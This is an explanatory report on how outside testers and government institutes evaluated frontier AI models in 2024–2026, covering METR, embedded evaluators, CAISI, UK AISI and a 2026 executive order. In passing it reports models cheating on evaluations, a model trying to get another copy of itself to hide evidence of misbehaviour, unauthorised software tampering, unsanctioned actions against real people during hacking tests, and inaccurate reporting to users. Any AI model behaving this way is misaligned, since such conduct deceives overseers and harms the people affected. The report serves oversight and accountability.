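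### GPT-5.6 Sol: deep access and an uncertain result

For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI first released in a limited preview, METR's main difficulty was interpreting the results. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it scored cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours when it scored cheating as success. The higher figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR did not disclose how much time it had to test the model.

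Cheating had already affected METR's results for an earlier model. GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook. METR's staff then reviewed the successful attempts, found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of them, and lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

It is not clear whether a cheating attempt should count as a success or a failure, because a model that extracts the hidden answer to a task has not shown whether it can do the work. Discarding the attempt avoids the question, but for GPT-5.6 Sol this left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about its limits. Testers could close the loopholes and run the tasks again, or build new tasks, but they may not have time for either before launch.

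METR still had enough evidence for a broad conclusion. It did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would fully automate AI research, or that the model met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. This judgement depended partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR's deeper access therefore made up for some of the weakness in its own measurements, but it also meant relying on the company METR was evaluating.

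OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found the incidents partly reassuring because the model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI noticed. This suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

METR's argument implies that better behavior in a successor model would be hard to interpret. Fewer incidents could mean that training had made the model more trustworthy, or that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that testers cannot settle this through a traditional evaluation before launch, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which more days with the API would not provide.

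### Three Anthropic models in autumn 2026

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how testers came to rely more on information from inside the company. On 9 June, METR published a preliminary evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. It had run the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks were not hard enough to provide one. METR (2026) thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and said a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

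For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic supplied much more information. METR (2026) relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's contribution to research. METR also had ten business days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible, and ran a small number of additional tests, including one of open-ended research and one of training a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

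METR's summary appeared on launch day, 1 September, alongside Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its general-use version, Fable 5.1.

Three weeks later, METR published a similar summary for Claude Opus 5.5, after another ten business days of API access and tests on five tasks. METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR said it did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety thresholds or assess the model's alignment, though readers who see "METR" in a system card could easily assume it had done both.

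The evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 had a different timing problem. METR (2026) published its observations on 9 November, the day Anthropic launched the model, but they dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot. METR believed that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. Early testing gives a developer more time to act on the findings, but it also left Anthropic 47 days in which to change the model. The best arrangement would be an early evaluation followed by a shorter check of the final version.

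On 5 November, before the Mythos 5.2 summary appeared, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a more thorough study that covered the same snapshot and drew on extensive internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. The Mythos 5.2 summary directs readers to this study for METR's broader view.

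Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Outsiders cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly, so they have to rely on METR's reputation.

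The same access allowed METR to check Anthropic's August 2026 risk report against a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could not have examined this as closely with API access alone. It gave its assessment in November, more than three months after 15 July.

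### GPT-6.1 Astra: a launch that OpenAI stopped

In late September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met the company's safety standards. The problems were with whether the model stayed within the scope of its task and its authorisation, and how accurately it reported back to the user. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI had not publicly defined these terms. Barez took staying within scope and authorisation to mean that a model given a goal should not assume it may do anything that helps achieve it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, explained accurate reporting as telling the user what the model had done, including any actions it could not complete.

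Public evidence does not show whether outside testers played any part in the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither Barez nor Baronchelli said they had, and Barez argued that such decisions should not depend only on a company's "voluntary process". Outsiders may have examined the model privately, or OpenAI may have found the problem by itself. UK AISI had reported that month that the earlier GPT-6 Astra tampered with software without permission in simulations, which is also a failure to stay within authorisation. This similarity does not show that the institute tested GPT-6.1 Astra or influenced the decision.

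Stopping the launch protected customers from whatever flaws the model had. Baronchelli thought OpenAI was right to stop it, and compared launching the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders also could not tell what OpenAI would have done if the results had been slightly better. Because the decision is voluntary, a company could still go ahead with a launch after a similar result.

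### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders much wider access in 2026, after details of the Hugging Face breach emerged. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can study training and internal use as well as the model about to go on sale. This could provide the evidence that METR said it would need to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that evades detection.

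OpenAI announced the first four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of the company's staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developer's control. They will look at whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it.

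METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can choose its own priorities within that run, and plans a second assessment of the systems that monitor models. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers watch and debug training. Its work is mainly for people inside the company, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

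Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The Safety and Security Committee, a body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete version and can also hear disputes.

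Under the pilot, Transluce will have early access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If it finds a serious flaw in one, the committee will learn about it but the public will not.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

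Critics said that these terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had a very narrow scope, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Von Arx's view, testers need to talk to employees to discover what their own work has overlooked. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, which could discourage employees from raising problems that OpenAI would prefer to keep quiet.

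Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, before OpenAI fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise, but welcomed the pilot because the partners were credible and nobody had forced the company to do it.

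OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

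The pilot gives outsiders more than the API access that METR had for most earlier evaluations, but less than Altman described in September. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. In its report on the first six weeks, Transluce plans to list what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

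## The American and British government testing institutes

Like METR and Apollo, the government institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. They differ from private testers in having public funding and staff who can work with classified information.

### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

On 29 August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda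 as not legally binding.

After the institute became CAISI in June 2025, the Trump administration renegotiated both agreements to fit its priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluations before and after launch, joint research and information sharing. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, which capability tests need. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

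Neither announcement mentions a minimum testing window, a deadline for handing over a model, a right to publish the results or a penalty for withholding a model. Under these terms, a developer could deliver a model two days before launch and still meet its commitment. CAISI did not promise to run any particular test or to report on it publicly.

Companies have practical reasons to cooperate. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to help evaluate AI systems during procurement. A developer that wants federal customers would be unwise to refuse to work with CAISI. The government can also act outside the agreements, as it did in June 2026 when its directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5.

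The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. Most of the centre's published work still carries the name CAISI.

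The same page says the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that does not mention models that deceive or escape their overseers. The centre must also represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it has to defend the companies whose models it tests for danger.

### What CAISI keeps to itself

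CAISI has published few of its evaluations. Those in NIST's 2026 news listings concern Chinese models, which CAISI tested after release. In August 2026, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The same month, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but did not disclose the document or its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

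CAISI appears to have stopped publishing test results while continuing to publish advice on methods. In the autumn it released draft guidance on measuring the extra help that AI gives a person attempting a dangerous task, and it is accepting comments until 22 February 2027.

There are good reasons to keep some results private. A detailed account of how a model helped with a chemical weapon could be dangerous, and a developer can fix a flaw without the public knowing about it. But when CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested a model and found it safe, found a problem that the developer fixed, found a problem that the developer ignored, or never received the model.

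### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes were more open in 2024. They agreed in April to test models jointly and share access to them, and published reports on two models before the end of the year.

The first model was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. In the American tests of AI development, the model had to improve other machine-learning systems. It achieved 57% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 48% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards of the version tested in most cases.

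The second was the full version of OpenAI's o1, which followed the September preview. In the American tests, it solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. It solved three cryptography exercises that no other model had solved. In AI development, it performed about as well as the best of the other models. The institutes did not conclude that either model was safe or unsafe, and warned that further testing might find more.

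The table gives the exact reporting lags and adds two later models on which UK AISI published a report.

| Model | Launch | Institute's report | Reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 58 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 2 days |

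When Anthropic launched the upgraded Sonnet, it announced that the two institutes had tested it. Customers couldn't read the results, including the finding that public jailbreaks worked, until four weeks later. The last two rows refer to the same post, about how Anthropic's models behave when their goals might conflict with their developer's. The Sonnet 4.5 system card included some of UK AISI's findings on launch day, so the 58 days apply only to the institute's own account.

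### UK AISI in 2025 and 2026

UK AISI began evaluating models in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems two years later, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. It has voluntary arrangements with several companies. The British government's memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with the institute, according to AISI's review of 2025. Google DeepMind has a separate research partnership with it. Microsoft signed an agreement with the institute in May 2026, the same day it signed one with CAISI. IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* suggested that Google and xAI had also agreed that day to give models to both institutes, but UK AISI announced only the Microsoft agreement.

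The institute's results show a rapid rise in dangerous capabilities. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. Between 2023 and 2025, the success rate on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself rose from 5% to 60%. However, AISI had at that point seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself without being asked.

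Some of AISI's tests are beyond most private organisations. In one, people without a scientific background tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also tested a selection of AI-written instructions in a laboratory to check that its scoring scheme identified ones that would work. Such experiments need participants, specialist staff and laboratory time, so a developer cannot expect one in the few days before a launch.

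The *Trends Report* is less useful for judging a particular model. Its charts show the best performance achieved by each date, and AISI deliberately leaves out comparisons between named models or companies. AISI also withholds details of its most sensitive tasks and acknowledges that it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities. Someone deciding whether to use a new model needs the institute's separate posts on individual launches, such as its spring 2026 reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

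These posts do not cover every model, and most of them concern hacking. In 2026 AISI also reported on subjects unconnected to any one launch. It attacked the monitoring systems that AI companies use to watch their own models, and in July it reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. In 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By spring 2026 it was measuring a doubling every few months, so a report published six months after a launch now describes a model much further behind the best available than it would have been at the earlier rate.

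### How long safeguards hold

UK AISI also measures how much work its experts need to get past a model's safeguards. Between two models released six months apart, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from around ten minutes to more than seven hours. Safeguards can therefore improve quickly when a company works on them. But the improvement was limited to the best-defended models and certain kinds of request, and the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

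The six hours the institute needed for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 do not show that safeguards had stopped improving, because its attacks were also improving and may have offset some of the progress.

All of these times fit within one working day. UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. A window of that length may therefore be long enough to break a model's safeguards, but it leaves little time for the developer to repair them and for the testers to check the repair. It also helps only if the safeguards are ready when the window opens. An expert's six hours does not predict how long a criminal would take, because few criminals have the institute's skill, but many more people can try after a launch and they have no deadline.

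### Flaws that developers fixed

The best-documented case in which a government finding led to a quick repair involves ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI launched it on 17 July 2025. CAISI had used early access to learn how the system worked, and it then attacked the released version and found two security flaws. An attacker who combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could take over the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. The attack worked about half the time.

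OpenAI said on 12 September that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving CAISI's report. The reporting lag was 57 days. The exposure period was shorter, but its length is unknown because OpenAI did not say when CAISI had reported the flaws. Publishing immediately would have given attackers a working method before the repair, so the long reporting lag probably did not harm users in this case.

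Anthropic published a similar account that month, saying that the American and British testers had found ways around the filters that guard its models against the worst misuse. In response, Anthropic fixed some weaknesses and redesigned part of the system. Both accounts come mainly from the companies, which had an interest in describing the collaboration as a success. Nobody has published a list of the flaws that the institutes reported and the developers did not fix.

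CAISI did not find these flaws before launch, but its early access to ChatGPT Agent made them easier to find afterwards. A complex product has many parts that attackers can combine, so testers may need to work on the finished system. An agreement that covers testing both before and after launch is therefore valuable, especially if the developer keeps staff available to act on the findings.

### The US-first dispute of September 2026

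Until autumn 2026, the two governments generally tested American models at around the same time. CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.5 and UK AISI had eight days. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that Politico first reported the request on 24 September and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

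The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the tests of Opus 4.5, unless the policy was recent or the Americans had needed only a slight head start.

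Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others, including international partners, "as quickly as possible". Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have the Anthropic model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

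On 22 September, two days before the story broke, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had not given to the institute. METR, a private non-profit, had ten business days with each of the two Anthropic models. If the reports are right, the institute, which belongs to an allied government, did not have that access.

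The security argument for excluding UK AISI has some force, because a model that can find flaws in American software puts the United States at risk as soon as anyone else has it, and the government may want time to repair its systems first. But the argument is weaker once a model goes on general sale, as Opus 5.5 did, because foreign customers can then use it anyway. With Opus 5.5, the British testers lost only the period before launch, when their findings could have changed the product. They could not catch up on Mythos 5.1 by buying access, because it remained in limited release.

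Testing in sequence doesn't have to shorten either institute's window if the developer starts early enough. But if the launch date is fixed and CAISI goes first, each day it spends testing leaves UK AISI one day less. CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.6. If UK AISI had been required to wait for CAISI to finish, Anthropic would have had to hand over the model sooner or delay the launch to leave any time for a British test.

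The White House reversed the decision within about three weeks. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, saying that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026) reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

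Butcher described the original decision as an order, while most other reports called it a request. The difference may not have mattered much, because Anthropic had reason to take even an informal request seriously. Three months earlier, the government had forced the company to cut off foreign users of Fable 5.

The reversal restored the earlier voluntary arrangement, but reports of it mentioned no guarantee that Washington would not repeat the request. The two governments still disagree about regulation. Narayan planned to argue in a speech on 12 October that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, while Trump had recently presided over a ceremony in Washington where AI companies signed a self-regulation pact.

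### Expertise, money and political control

Governments know things about weapons that they cannot share with private testers. A biologist at a non-profit can judge whether a model's answer is scientifically correct, but a tester with access to classified research may also be able to judge whether it supplies the step that real weapons programmes found difficult. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that this kind of testing depends on technical and security expertise that only bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI, and their partner agencies, have. Microsoft benefits from good relations with both governments, but her claim is plausible for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It is less plausible for jailbreaks, which private companies and hobbyists often find within hours.

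Government institutes also don't need fees from the companies whose models they test. But CAISI's public funding is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Buying ten unpublished software flaws for a harder hacking test, at the highest price Chris Canal gave, would use a tenth of CAISI's annual funding.

CAISI can do more with its budget by working with companies. In October 2026, Scale AI, which builds tests and supplies data for AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI. The benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The best models answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the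 questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied much of the capacity to build the test. This is a sensible division of labour, but it brings back part of the independence problem, because Scale also does business with the AI industry and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. The benchmark appeared 20 months after the partnership began in February 2025. A government that waits for a developer to announce a new model before designing a test will be too late, so it has to build tests for capabilities that models do not yet have.

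CAISI has also struggled to keep its leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

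Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. A centre with the president's attention might be both better able to delay a dangerous launch and less free to criticise a company the president favours. No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI finding, but so few results are public that outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

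UK AISI has more money and publishes more, but it has had serious trouble with its own tests. In August 2026 it disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its hacking evaluations, and that it had changed its procedures in response, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Testing a dangerous capability can cause the harm it is meant to prevent, and testers on a short deadline are more tempted to start before the test environment is secure. In October the institute published an update on its security changes. It also published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply chain attack. CAISI has published guidance on preparing for such incidents.

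UK AISI's greatest weakness is that almost all the models it most needs to test belong to American companies. Britain can pay for laboratories, staff and computing power, but as long as access is voluntary, an American company or the White House can withhold a model from the institute until launch day.

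## The 2026 US executive order and the staggered launch of GPT-5.6

The Trump administration spent its first year removing rules for AI developers. It began to consider reviewing models before launch after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could exploit security flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. *US to evaluate upcoming models* states that 50 organisations used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, they reportedly found thousands of flaws in widely used programs.

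The limited release gave these organisations time to fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool. It also left a private company to decide who could use a powerful hacking system. The announcement alarmed officials and led the White House to back some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

In late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the risks. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The plan would not have covered sales to anyone else. Around the same time, the White House opposed Anthropic's proposal to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations.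 Officials cited national security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government.

### The draft that Trump did not sign

By May the White House had drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and it invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), reports that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

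David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called him shortly before the decision and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Politico reported another explanation, that the companies' chief executives could not attend and would have sent more junior people. Trump's public remarks fit Sacks's argument better, although most of what is known about the decision comes from unnamed officials.

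Press reports disagree about whether the draft would have forced companies to take part. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described a mandatory 90-day review and said officials later softened the draft's reporting requirements. But the leaked text, published in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, describes a voluntary framework and contains no reporting requirements for developers. It also rules out licensing in the same words as the order Trump eventually signed. SiliconANGLE wrote that developers would submit models "at least" 90 days before release, but the text says "up to 90 days".

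Davis Wright Tremaine considers the length of government access the only substantive difference between the two versions. In its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR also points out a change in who speaks for NIST.

| | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
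| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Licensing or preclearance | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Who decides which models qualify | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Director of the NSA |
| How agencies consult NIST | Through its director | Through the Commerce Secretary, who acts through NIST's director |

Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the technology industry. Cooksey thought Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document.

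The shorter period makes the reviews easier to staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein questioned whether CAISI could handle the workload under the draft, noting that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would be examining about six models at any time if each review took 90 days, and about two if each took 30. But with only 30 days, reviewers would have a third as much time to find problems in each model.

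### How the signed order works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June without a public ceremony. Much of it concerns the government's own defences. It directs agencies to strengthen their networks and to set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 3 deals with new AI models.

The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can hack. The order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop it and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is still in development.

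The label depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also very capable at hacking. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements with developers.

Developers can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the access comes "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Press accounts describe the end of this period differently. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* counts the 30 days back from release to the public, and TechRadar's *New Trump executive order requests AI companies voluntarily allow the White House* counts them back from release to the market.

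The 30 days therefore end when a limited release begins. If a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 March and allows the full period, trusted partners could receive it on 31 March. The launch could follow the next day or months later, because the order sets no length for the limited release and no minimum time before launch. The government's access can also be shorter, since the order allows "up to" 30 days and, like the CAISI agreements, sets no minimum.

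The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote "secure innovation" and to protect critical infrastructure, so a bank or an electricity company might use the model to find weaknesses in its systems before criminals do. The order does not require these partners to test the model's safety or publish their findings, and it does not mention independent testers. Early access could reduce the harm from a dangerous launch even if nobody learned anything new about the model, but only if the partners fixed the weaknesses in time.

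Under the last part of Section 3, nothing in the section should be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can decline to take part and launch anyway. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or to become trusted partners themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether officials will use the review to extract concessions from developers.

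The promise not to require permission also applies only to Section 3, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government's export-control directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic says the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Taking part in a voluntary review therefore does not protect a developer from a compulsory order later.

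OpenAI's Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and executives at Google and Anthropic also praised it. OpenAI went further in a policy paper that called for compulsory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump’s new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

### GPT-5.6: a limited release at the government's request

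The first test of the new approach came before the framework existed. On 24 June, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the government wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners before offering it more widely. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request followed conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, and calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The government had already opposed wider access to Mythos Preview, but that model was in limited release.

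OpenAI began the preview in late June with three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Selected organisations could use them through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but ordinary ChatGPT users could not. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* gives some evidence of why officials were concerned. On a test of exploiting software flaws, Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview while producing a third as many tokens. It also found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and built parts of attacks on them, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself under the conditions OpenAI tested.

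It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of users. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", which implies that they could reject individual customers. In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean merely that it told officials who the customers were. The announcement did not include any criteria for choosing customers or how long the government had been able to test the models.

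OpenAI had also briefed the government on its plans and the models' abilities before the preview. It had reason to accept the request even without a legal obligation, because Fable 5 was still offline when Altman spoke to staff. OpenAI said the preview was the best route to a wider release within weeks, but it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". It argued that the delay kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

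During the preview, outside red-teamers kept looking for ways to misuse the models, and OpenAI watched whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. Safeguards against hacking risk blocking such work because a programmer repairing a flaw may ask the same questions as an attacker who wants to exploit it. OpenAI also had a process for reproducing newly reported jailbreaks, fixing them and adding them to later tests. METR evaluated Sol in June but could not robustly measure its abilities.

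OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began. In it, OpenAI still judged that Sol's hacking risk had not reached "Critical", the highest level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI estimated that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those of earlier models. Users whose legitimate requests were blocked could retry them on a weaker model. OpenAI also warned that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, although this remained rare.

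The main change was in who could use the models. The tenfold figure compares Sol with earlier models, so it does not show that the preview improved the safeguards. The card's summary of key findings mentions no flaw that the preview uncovered. The preview announcement and the card both say OpenAI spent more than 700,000 chip-hours on automated attacks, equal to running one A100 chip for about 80 years. Because OpenAI had already reported this figure when the preview began, it doesn't show how much testing the extra two weeks added.

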